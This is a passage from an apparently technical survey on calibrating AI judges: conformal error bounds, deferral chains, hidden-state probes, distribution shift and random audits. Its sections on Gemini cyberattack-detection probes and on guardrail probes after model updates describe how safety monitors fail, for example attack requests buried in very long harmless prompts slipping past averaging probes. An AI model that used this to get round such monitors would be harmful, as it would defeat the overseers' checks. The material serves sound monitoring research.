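SCOPE is designed to keep the error rate at the target on average over calibration sets, but an operator has only one set, and an unlucky one can give a cut-off that is too loose. With a 10% target, the error rate for a judge called Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% across 1,000 splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Some of that spread is sampling noise in the test halves, but with an average so close to the target, many individual splits must have exceeded it.

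Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a stronger kind of guarantee. The user chooses α and a second number, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true error rate among accepted verdicts is at most α. A cut-off passes only if a true error rate of α would produce so few calibration errors with a probability of δ or less. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so the limit can be computed exactly. With α and δ both at 0.10, it is much stricter than SCOPE's:

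| Accepted calibration cases | Errors SCOPE allows | Errors the binomial test allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Cannot pass |
| 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 87 |

Jung and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing, which starts with the strictest cut-off and loosens it step by step, stopping at the first failure. The procedure can end up with a bad cut-off only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. Testing many cut-offs and keeping the best would be riskier, because any of the bad ones could pass by luck.

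They also pass cases up a chain of judges, starting with Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model. If its confidence is too low, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and if that model's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the system withholds a verdict. Each judge is allotted a third of the total δ and has its own cut-off, calibrated on the cases that the earlier judges did not decide, so the probability that any of the three exceeds the target is at most δ.

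On TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement with human labels. The chain accepted 55.7% of cases and reached the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, consistent with the guarantee of at least 90% at δ = 0.10. GPT-4 with an uncorrected cut-off accepted a similar share, 57.7%, but reached the target in only 47.5% of splits.

The chain can also save money. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. A chain without GPT-4 agreed with them 80.3% of the time on the 68.3% of cases it accepted, for about an eighth of the cost.

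Jung and colleagues compute their confidence score by prompting a judge five times, each time with five examples of human preferences, and averaging the probabilities. They call this "Simulated Annotators" because each set of examples can come from a different person. For GPT-4 on one benchmark, the AUROC rose from 0.642 with a single prompt to 0.723 with real annotators' labels. It also reached 0.705 when the labels in the examples were random, so simulating people seems to explain little of the gain.

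The cases the chain withheld were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on withheld cases, compared with 90.2% on accepted ones. Anyone reviewing the withheld cases would therefore see more disputed cases than usual.

Badshah and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted 24.6% to 54.3% of verdicts and the *Trust or Escalate* rule accepted 17.1% to 22.6%. The comparison is uneven because *Trust or Escalate* gives the stronger guarantee, and they ran it with a cruder confidence score, a vote among five prompts that can take only three values.

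### Searching the web before withholding

A judge may be unsure because it lacks a fact that it could look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues therefore let a fact-checking judge search the web before the system withholds a case:

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. If the entropy of its true-or-false probabilities is below a first cut-off, the system accepts the verdict.
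2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question and gives the judge the top three results. If the entropy of the new verdict is below a second cut-off, the system accepts that verdict.
3. Otherwise, it withholds the case for human review, which the experiments leave out.

The table shows acceptance rates for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers, with a target error rate of 20%.

| Dataset | Memory only | With web search |
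|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% |

Much of the gain on HotpotQA came from the second prompt itself, even without search results. As a control, Badshah and colleagues ran the second step with the search results left blank, and the acceptance rate still rose from 5% to 57%. They write that the controls without search reached at most 7%, but that is true only of the other two controls. On TriviaQA, the blank version reached 83%.

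The guarantee is also weaker than the title of the paper suggests. The binomial bound holds for one pair of cut-offs chosen in advance, whereas the system searches a grid of up to a million pairs and keeps the one that accepts most. This gives luck the many chances that fixed-sequence testing avoids. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report a corrected version, which divides δ by the number of pairs:

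| Dataset and target | Acceptance, uncorrected | Acceptance, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 10% | 63% | 1% |
| PopQA, 10% | 87% | 0% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions, 20% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA, 20% | 74% | 30% |

The guarantee is proved only for the corrected rates. The correction is very cautious because neighbouring cut-offs accept almost the same cases. Without it, the average error rate still stayed at or below the target in every experiment. A better correction would probably give rates between those in the two columns. An operator who needs a formal bound today would have to use the lower, corrected rates or fix a short list of cut-offs before looking at the labels.

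### Choosing among many answers

Graders often have to choose the best of ten or twenty answers, rather than the better of two. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, split this choice into two stages, the first of which produces a shortlist. To set its length, they have the judge rank the answers in each calibration case and record the rank of the answer people preferred. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, they take the 90th smallest of these ranks. If that rank is 3, the shortlist for every new case is the judge's top three answers.

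When a new case's rank is sorted together with the calibration ranks, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so the shortlist has at least a 90% chance of containing the preferred answer. This is standard conformal prediction, and its proof doesn't have the gap in SCOPE's proof.

In the second stage, the system accepts the judge's choice if its lead over the rest of the shortlist is above a cut-off calibrated with a binomial test, as in *Trust or Escalate*. If each stage has a 10% error limit, the combined agreement should be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This figure assumes that the shortlist misses the preferred answer no more often among accepted cases than overall. Li and colleagues support that assumption with experiments.

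With ten candidates per case on TL;DR, the judge gpt-oss-120b agreed with people on 58% of cases when it had to answer them all. The two-stage method accepted 70% of cases and met the 81% target in 96.8% of splits. A single-stage version with the same confidence measure accepted 56% and met the target in 76.4%.

Li and colleagues attribute the single-stage failures to the number of candidates. As candidates are added, higher confidence no longer reliably means better agreement. But fixed-sequence testing is valid even without that relationship. It should stop early and accept fewer cases, while still meeting the target in 90% of splits. The averages are also puzzling, because single-stage agreement averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which would normally put almost every split above 81%. The shortlist may well help, but it isn't clear from these results why.

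For judges that give ratings, conformal methods produce a range instead of accepting or withholding a verdict. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds ranges meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. With GPT-4o mini rating summaries from 1 to 5, one method's ranges averaged 0.69 points wide for consistency and 2.62 for coherence. The coherence ranges cover most of the scale, so they would be little help. On reasoning datasets of about 200 cases, coverage averaged as low as 69% for one method, so far below 90% that some condition of the guarantee must have failed. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the ranges of several judges and recalibrates the result on held-out cases.

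### Useless scores

A bound can hold even if the error score is useless. Suppose again that the grader is wrong 20% of the time and the score is random, but the operator uses the *Trust or Escalate* procedure with α and δ at 0.10. If the strictest cut-off accepts 22 calibration cases, the cut-off passes only if all 22 verdicts are right, which has a 0.7% chance of happening. In the other 99.3% of calibration sets, the procedure withholds every verdict, so the guarantee holds but the operator gains nothing from the grader.

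Even a random score can accept nearly every verdict if the grader is accurate enough. When Badshah and colleagues combined Qwen2.5-32B's judgments from both response orders, it was wrong on 10.6% of RewardBench pairs. SCOPE accepted 98.3% of its verdicts at a target error rate of 10%, but the score had to remove only a few errors to meet that target. The acceptance rate is therefore informative about the score only when the grader's overall error rate is well above the target.

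### Groups with many errors

All these bounds apply to accepted verdicts taken together. Suppose nine tenths of the accepted cases come from a group with a 5% error rate and one tenth from a group with a 55% error rate. The overall rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%

A grader can meet a 10% bound on errors among accepted verdicts and still be wrong more often than right on a small group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted verdicts are wrong, which meets the bound exactly, and 55 of those errors fall in a group of 100 cases. If that group consists of answers in one language, people who use that language would get verdicts less accurate than a coin flip, even though the system's guarantee is valid.

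The 10% bound applies to accepted verdicts as a group, so an individual verdict can have a higher chance of being wrong. Verdicts just inside the cut-off are usually riskier than the average accepted one.

The operator can calibrate a separate cut-off for each group, but only for groups they can identify in advance, and this takes more labels. A group that makes up a tenth of a 500-case calibration set has only 50 cases. With α and δ at 0.10, the binomial test allows at most one error if the cut-off accepts all 50, so even a grader that is wrong on 5% of the group would usually fail the test and have to accept fewer verdicts. For all the bounds to hold together with 90% probability, the operator would also have to divide δ among the groups, which makes each test stricter.

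### Labels that are wrong

The labels in the calibration set also define what counts as an error. Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement with human labels, as their title indicates, which is weaker than guaranteeing correctness.

Random labelling mistakes make the rule stricter than it needs to be. If annotators mislabel 10% of calibration cases at random, even a perfect grader appears to be wrong 10% of the time and has difficulty meeting a 10% target. Badshah and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in SCOPE's calibration sets. With the Llama judge on MT-Bench, flipping 5% of the labels cut the acceptance rate from 54.8% to 14.7%, and flipping 10% cut it to 2.2%. The error rate on the untouched test labels also fell, so the operator gets fewer usable verdicts but is still protected against excess errors.

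Mistakes that the annotators share with the grader have the opposite effect. Suppose that in 15% of accepted cases, both mistake a confident wrong answer for a correct one, and in another 8% only the grader is wrong. The error rate measured on the calibration set is 8%, so the cut-off appears to meet a 10% target, but the true rate is 23%. More labels from the same annotators would reduce the uncertainty around the 8% estimate without bringing it closer to the true rate.

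*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* takes the labels for its main results from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong. A verdict counts as correct if it matches that mark. For Qwen3-14B judging answers to Natural Questions, with a 15% target, the system accepted 56% of verdicts under these labels and none when an answer had to match the reference word for word. Exact matching marks many good answers wrong, so Qwen2.5-7B's labels are probably closer to the truth. But the guarantee covers only agreement with Qwen2.5-7B, so an error it shares with a Qwen judge counts as a correct verdict.

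### Calibrating a probe

Conformal methods work with any error score, so a probe can take the place of entropy. If it ranks errors better, the operator can accept more verdicts at the same target. The effect can be large. Suppose a grader is wrong 25% of the time, the target is 10%, and the scores of right and wrong verdicts follow two equal normal distributions. Ignoring the margin for luck, the acceptance rate is:

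| AUROC | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 41% |
| 0.80 | 55% |

A gain of 0.05 in AUROC thus adds 14 to 17 percentage points. The probe of Radharapu and colleagues beat stated confidence on JudgeBench by an average of only 0.012, which would add very little. Its better-calibrated probabilities wouldn't help either, since only the order of the scores affects which verdicts a conformal rule accepts.

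In an appendix to *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues calibrated a probe, a small neural network that reads the judge's last-layer hidden state at the verdict and predicts whether the verdict is correct. They divided the calibration set into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four, rather than training the probe on a separate labelled set. Calibration cases and new cases therefore get scores from slightly different probes, so exchangeability holds only approximately.

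They also tested a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to make the same prediction. Unlike a usual probe, it changes how the judge processes the text. The table shows acceptance rates for Qwen3-8B with web search and without the correction for trying many cut-offs.

| Dataset and target | Entropy | Probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 10% | 63% | 14% | 70% |
| Natural Questions, 10% | 2% | 7% | 28% |
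| PopQA, 10% | 87% | 82% | 94% |
| HotpotQA, 10% | 4% | 2% | 44% |
| Natural Questions, 15% | 24% | 42% | 64% |
| HotpotQA, 15% | 49% | 47% | 76% |

Across four datasets and five targets, the probe accepted more verdicts than entropy in five of the 20 combinations, fewer in seven and the same share in eight. All three scores kept the average error rate within the target. For this judge, reading the hidden state with a probe was no better overall than computing the entropy of two token probabilities, which requires no training.

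The adapter matched or beat entropy in 19 of the 20 combinations, often by a wide margin. The labels evidently contained enough information to predict the judge's errors much better than entropy does, but the probe, a small network, didn't extract it from the last layer. Radharapu and colleagues got their best-calibrated probes from middle layers, so reading only the last layer may have limited this one. It also had at most 1,000 labelled cases to learn from, a quarter of the number they used.

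## When the cases change

Probes, withholding thresholds, deferral policies and conformal bounds all depend on past labelled cases. When new cases differ from the old ones (distribution shift), a method that did well in testing can fail without any sign.

### Four changes and what they break

Suppose a company uses a grader to accept or reject a chatbot's answers to customers. The inputs change if customers start writing in Spanish. The grader's error rate changes if the company switches to a chatbot whose mistakes are harder to spot. The standard for a right answer changes if the company cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30, since an answer that promises a refund after 45 days becomes wrong even though its text is the same. The grader changes if the company upgrades the model behind it. Several of these changes can happen at once.

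| Change | Probe | Withholding threshold | Deferral policy | Conformal bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | May stop separating right from wrong | Withholds too many or too few | Reviewers' accuracy may change too | Can fail without reweighting |
| New error rate | Ranking can survive, probabilities don't | Accepts more errors if the rate rises | Underestimates or overestimates the gain from asking | Can fail if the rate rises |
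| New standard | Predicts errors under the old rules | Limits errors under the old rules | Needs reviewers who know the new rules | Covers agreement with the old labels |
| New grader | Hidden states move | Scores move across the cut-off | Grader's weak spots move | Covers only the old grader |

If only the error rate changes, a score can still rank verdicts as well as before while giving the wrong probability of error. In the earlier example of 1,000 verdicts, 150 were wrong, the AUROC was 0.75, and withholding 200 left an error rate of 10% among the rest. If the number of errors doubles to 300 and the scores keep the same distribution among wrong verdicts and among right ones, the AUROC is still 0.75. But the old cut-off now withholds about 248 verdicts and lets through 158 errors, so 21% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. Once someone has measured the new error rate, they can correct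 the probabilities by multiplying each verdict's odds of error by (0.30/0.70) / (0.15/0.85) = 2.4, which turns a 20% chance of error into 38%.

A new standard is harder to notice, because the texts, the verdicts and the hidden states can all stay the same. Only new labels can reveal the change. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for an unchanged judge coming to agree less with people as users, policies or cases change. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibrated probabilities on new cases from old labels alone. For example, two companies might have identical texts and scores, but the grader might be right 75% of the time under one company's rules and 25% under the other's. Without labels, a user would have to assign the same probability to both, so it would be at least 25 points off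 for one.

Deferral is also vulnerable to changes in the reviewers, even if the grader and the cases stay the same. For instance, the fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's experiment became more accurate with practice.

### Two models judging their own code

Campos and colleagues tested several error scores for graders under two of these shifts. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote up to ten programs per problem and then said, in one word and without reasoning, whether each program was correct. A verdict counted as right if it agreed with the tests. The graders' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on correct and incorrect programs, ranged from 57% to 74%.

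For the first shift, they trained each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on programs in another of the three, using different problems. For the second, they trained on one benchmark and tested on another, using LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. The probe is a logistic regression on one layer's hidden state just before the verdict, trained on 1,024 programs. The table compares how well the probe and the verdict's probability predict verdict errors, measured by AUROC. L→B means trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench.

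| Judge and signal | Same language | New language | L→L | L→B | B→B | B→L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, probability | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 |
| gpt-oss, probability | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.544 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.476 |

Without a shift, hidden states predicted the grader's errors clearly better than the verdict's probability did. On LiveCodeBench and the three language sets, every method that used hidden states had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.83, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for the verdict's probability. Switching to a new programming language lowered the AUROC of each of the two probes by about 0.1. The AUROC of the verdict's probability hardly changed, since that method has almost nothing to fit, but for gpt-oss it was close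 to chance anyway.

The probes failed completely when tested on a benchmark they weren't trained on. The gpt-oss probe fell from 0.829 to 0.478 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than chance. Poor transfer explains at most part of that fall, because a gpt-oss probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.507. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on BigCodeBench reached 0.639, so most of its loss came from training on a different benchmark.

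The judges' published acceptance rates suggest that the probe may have learned little more than which verdict the model was about to give, which would explain the gpt-oss result. On LiveCodeBench, 80% of the programs passed the tests, but gpt-oss accepted only 45%. Together with its balanced accuracy, this implies that about 73% of its rejections were wrong, compared with 11% of its acceptances. A rule that marks every rejection as wrong and every acceptance as right would have an AUROC of 0.81. On BigCodeBench, about 36% of its rejections and 41% of its acceptances were wrong, and the same rule would have an AUROC of 0.47. These figures, which come from one of three divisions of the data, are very close to the probe's 0.829 and 0.478.

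For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the two verdicts had similar error rates, so predicting errors from the verdict alone would be near chance. The probe's AUROC of 0.699 must therefore reflect something more. Anyone who reports an AUROC for verdict errors could also report the AUROC for the verdict alone, which takes no extra labels and would show how much of the result the verdict explains.

Predictors of whether a program is correct transferred between the benchmarks much better. Those trained on LiveCodeBench had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.59 to 0.69 of those trained on BigCodeBench itself. They seem to work mainly by recognising hard problems. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem, before any code was written, did as well as one also given the program. Hard problems make programs more likely to fail on both benchmarks, but whether they make the verdict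 more likely to be wrong depends on whether the judge tends to accept or reject programs, and that tendency differed between the benchmarks.

The verdict predictors were also better at identifying problems on which the grader was unreliable than at identifying its individual mistakes. When the language changed, the trained methods had AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.65 among programs for the same problem.

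### The causally localized subspace

A probe can use any feature that goes along with errors in its training data, including features that belong to one programming language. Campos and colleagues therefore adapted a method that Jing Huang and colleagues had developed for questions in ordinary language. It looks for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict:

1. Choose two programs that the model judged correctly, and call them the base and the source.
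2. Run the model on both and stop at the same layer, just before the verdict.
3. Replace the base's values along six directions with the source's values, and leave the rest of its hidden state alone.
4. Let the base run continue and see whether it now ends with the source's verdict.
5. Adjust the six directions and repeat with other pairs, up to 20,480 in all, until the swap reliably carries the verdict across.

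In symbols, the new hidden state is

h = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

where the six columns of R are the directions. If a hidden state had only three numbers and the method used only the first, swapping a source of (−1, 3, 4) into a base of (2, 5, 1) would give (−1, 5, 1). The six directions together span a small subspace of the full hidden state.

Two methods compute an error score from this subspace. The "value probe" is a logistic regression on the six numbers, trained to tell accepted programs from rejected ones using only cases that the model judged correctly. It gives a verdict a high error score if its output is near 0.5. "Counterfactual simulation" inserts the six numbers into 16 fixed runs on other programs and measures how consistently those runs adopt the verdict. If the insertion has little effect, the error score is high.

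| Judge and method | Same language | New language | L→L | L→B | B→B | B→L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.579 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-Coder, simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.453 | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.605 |
| gpt-oss, simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.779 | 0.572 | 0.601 | 0.556 |

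For Qwen3-Coder, both methods lost 0.03 when the language changed, while the ordinary probe lost 0.09. Across the six pairs of languages, the value probe beat the best other method by an average of 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. The choice of directions mattered, because value probes on six random directions at the same layer had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.61 in a new language, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned directions. The value probe takes no more compute to run than an ordinary probe, but learning the directions takes several GPU-hours per layer.

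For gpt-oss, neither method did significantly better than the other. At some layers the swap transferred the verdict more than 90% of the time, but the value probe there had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random directions. The swap finds what determines the verdict, which may not help predict whether the verdict is right. If the judge misreads the task and settles firmly on the wrong answer, its hidden state can encode that answer as clearly as a right one.

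Localization did not make the method transfer to BigCodeBench either, and both of Qwen3-Coder's scores there fell below 0.5. Transfer from BigCodeBench gave scores of 0.680 and 0.695, only slightly above the 0.669 that the verdict's probability reached without any training.

### From short prompts to long ones

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) study probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks buried in huge amounts of harmless code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The problem with longer prompts comes from how a probe combines many hidden states, so it could also affect an error probe that reads a judge's long reasoning.

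| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

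Averaging scores over all tokens dilutes the signal from a short attack in a long prompt. If an attack's 500 tokens each score +4 and all other tokens score −1, the average is 1.5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and −0.997 in one of 900,000. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more heavily, but its result is still an average.

Using only the highest scores avoids dilution but raises more false alarms on long prompts, which have more chances to contain a suspicious-looking token. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger one 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a design that averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked well but required 22 times the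 resources.

They then paired the chosen probe with a language-model classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies a prompt when its score is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the pair had a lower error rate than either one alone, although the error bars are wide. One such combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

This is deferral to a model instead of a human. It is attractive when the cases change because the second classifier, Flash, was not fitted to a set of short examples, and it handled long attacks about as well as short ones. However, Flash receives only the cases with uncertain probe scores. If an averaging probe gave buried attacks very low scores, they would pass without being sent to Flash.

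### A new version of the grader

Operators often update a model but keep the probe that reads it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how updates affect probes built for four purposes, such as detecting harmful requests and private data. Across 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update, whether a probe still worked well depended mainly on the kind of update. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with small sets of added weights did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning an already quantized model did so in 54%.

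Probes trained afresh on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the hidden states. Duan also repaired old probes without new labels, by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map between the two sets of hidden states. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each hidden state by its relation to a set of reference examples, which made probes less sensitive to fine-tuning.

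A probe's threshold can stop working even when its AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model. In 11 of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in any test. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce that increase. When the scores of harmful and harmless prompts shift together, their order stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change.

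Shire and Kim fixed the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the cut-off that flagged 1% of them. A map between hidden states wasn't enough, because with one common type of map, the AUROC held up but the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test.

An operator can do something similar for verdict errors by keeping a set of cases with their human answers. After an upgrade, the new grader judges the same cases, and a program compares its verdicts with the stored answers. This gives new labels for a probe, a threshold or a conformal bound without further human work, as long as the grading standard hasn't changed.

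Those labels can differ a lot from the old ones. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had successive versions of several models review the same 24 research papers. Told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 gave accepting scores to 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 to 12%. With other prompts, the gap between the versions was still at least 43 points. Some disagreement is noise, but in one series of models, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that the rank correlation between judges' rankings was 0.51 across versions and at least 0.70 across repeated runs of one version.

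Even a change of settings can invalidate a conformal bound. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) used eight small models to answer multiple-choice questions with sets of answers that were meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The sets included it 90.2% of the time on average when the settings were the same as in calibration, but 63.9% when the numerical precision or the temperature differed, although the models and questions were the same. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31, so a right answer in second place can fall below a cut-off it cleared before.

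If a grader's results suddenly change, the operator needs to know whether the cause is the grader or the cases. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes grading a fixed "anchor set" at intervals. New traffic can't affect those items, so any change in their scores beyond ordinary noise must come from the grader. The items' human labels are fixed too, so the anchor set won't show a change in the standard unless someone labels the items again.

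### Weighted conformal prediction

If only the inputs have changed, it is possible to adjust a conformal bound without new labels. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weight is the likelihood ratio:

w(x) = probability of x among new cases / probability of x among calibration cases

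Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration cases are chats and 200 are coding tasks, while new traffic is 20% chats and 80% coding tasks. Each chat gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each coding task a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the grader is wrong on 5% of chats and 20% of coding tasks, it makes 40 errors on each type in the calibration set, for an unweighted error rate of 8%. The weighted rate is (40 × 0.25 + 40 × 4) / 1,000 = 17%, which is the true rate on the new traffic.

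The weights also reduce how much the labels can tell an operator. A common formula for the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

In the example it gives about 308, so 1,000 labelled cases are worth roughly as much as 308 from the new traffic would be.

The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues applies to sets or ranges that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. The weighted version counts each calibration score in proportion to its weight w, rather than once, and also reserves a share for the new case based on that case's weight. A bound on errors among accepted verdicts would need its own proof, though the reason for the weights is the same.

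One test of the method used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. The predicted ranges were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Without a shift, the unweighted ranges did so 90.2% of the time. After a deliberate shift in two of the inputs, this fell to 82.2%, and using the correct weights raised it to 90.8%.

In practice, nobody knows the correct weights. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration cases from new ones, which requires only unlabelled data. If p is the estimated probability that a case is new, its weight is p / (1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out. For example, if p = 0.8, the weight is 4. In their test, estimated weights worked as well as the true ones.

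Weighting cases is much harder with text than with five variables, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can often separate old cases from new ones almost perfectly. Then p approaches 1 and the weight becomes very large, so a few cases outweigh all the others. Even with five inputs, one of the study's classifiers sometimes gave p = 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers had to cap p at 0.99.

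Newer methods try to reduce the number of inputs, do without the ratio, or limit it. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) first converts each prompt into a few hundred numbers, but warns that the weights can still become very uneven if the shift is large. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) avoids estimating the ratio. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) sets a limit on the ratio and restricts the new system's behaviour to stay within it. An operator can restrict their own model's outputs in this way, but not what customers write.

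*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates the weights from the model's sorted scores for the possible answers. For a grader with two verdicts, these scores reduce to a single number, its confidence. This is easy to work with, but the method then assumes that verdicts with the same confidence are right equally often on old and new cases, which may well be false when the task changes.

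### Judges on unfamiliar tasks

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, calibrated eight open-weight judges on one task and tested them on another, in 336 combinations. For each answer, the conformal method returns "correct", "incorrect" or both, and should include the true label at least 90% of the time. With ordinary calibration, it included the true label 88.2% of the time on average, and fell below 90% in 128 of the 336 combinations.

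Their own method divides the cases into three groups by topic and wording, and estimates each group's share of the old and new cases. It then returns every answer that is plausible given the uncertainty in those shares. This raised the average to 96.2% and reduced the number of combinations below 90% to 48.

Much of the improvement came from deciding fewer cases. The average set grew from 1.61 to 1.87 answers. If no set was empty, the judge settled on a single answer in about 39% of cases before and 13% after. A set with both answers always contains the truth, so every miss came from one of these decided cases, and about 30% of them were wrong with either method. A guarantee that the set contains the truth 90% of the time therefore doesn't guarantee that 90% of accepted verdicts are right.

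A simple correction fitted to a few labelled cases from the new task can work better than a more complex one fitted to the old task. Afrin and Shihab adjusted judges' stated probabilities on one task and applied the adjustment to another, in 1,176 combinations of judge, answer source and task. A common two-parameter adjustment fitted to the old task did harm in 34% of transfers, while a one-parameter adjustment fitted to 16 labelled cases from the new task did harm in 9%. The difference in the judge's accuracy between the two tasks was not a reliable warning of harm, since its correlation with the harm was only 0.25 and could be due to chance.

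Fact-checking bounds have the same weakness. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that these bounds often failed when the calibration data came from a different source. Some scoring methods looked robust with one model and failed with another, so a method's success with one grader is weak evidence that it will work with another.

### A random audit of accepted verdicts

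A random audit works for all four methods and all four changes. The operator draws accepted verdicts at random from current use and has people judge the same cases without seeing the grader's verdicts. Unlike a conformal bound carried over from old cases, the resulting estimate doesn't depend on those cases.

If a fraction p of accepted verdicts is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. Finding no errors in 300 checks therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, if the checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. At two minutes a case, 300 checks take ten hours.

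| Errors found in 300 checks | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

Large failures show up much sooner. If the error rate among accepted verdicts had risen from 10% to 21%, as in the example at the start of this section, 300 checks would find about 63 errors instead of 30.

The sample has to be random. Customer complaints and the grader's least confident verdicts are useful for finding errors, but they can't be used to estimate the overall rate this way. Like a conformal bound, the limit applies to accepted verdicts as a whole, not to each group within them. A group that makes up a tenth of the traffic would get about 30 of the 300 checks, and finding no errors in 30 shows only that the group's error rate is below about 10%. The reviewers must also apply the current standard correctly, since an error they share with the grader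 won't be counted.

The operator can also use audit labels to repair whatever has failed, by retraining a probe, recalibrating its scores or replacing an old calibration set. Labels on accepted verdicts are enough to justify a stricter cut-off, but a looser one also requires labels on verdicts that the system currently withholds. Those labels are available if people already review the withheld cases.

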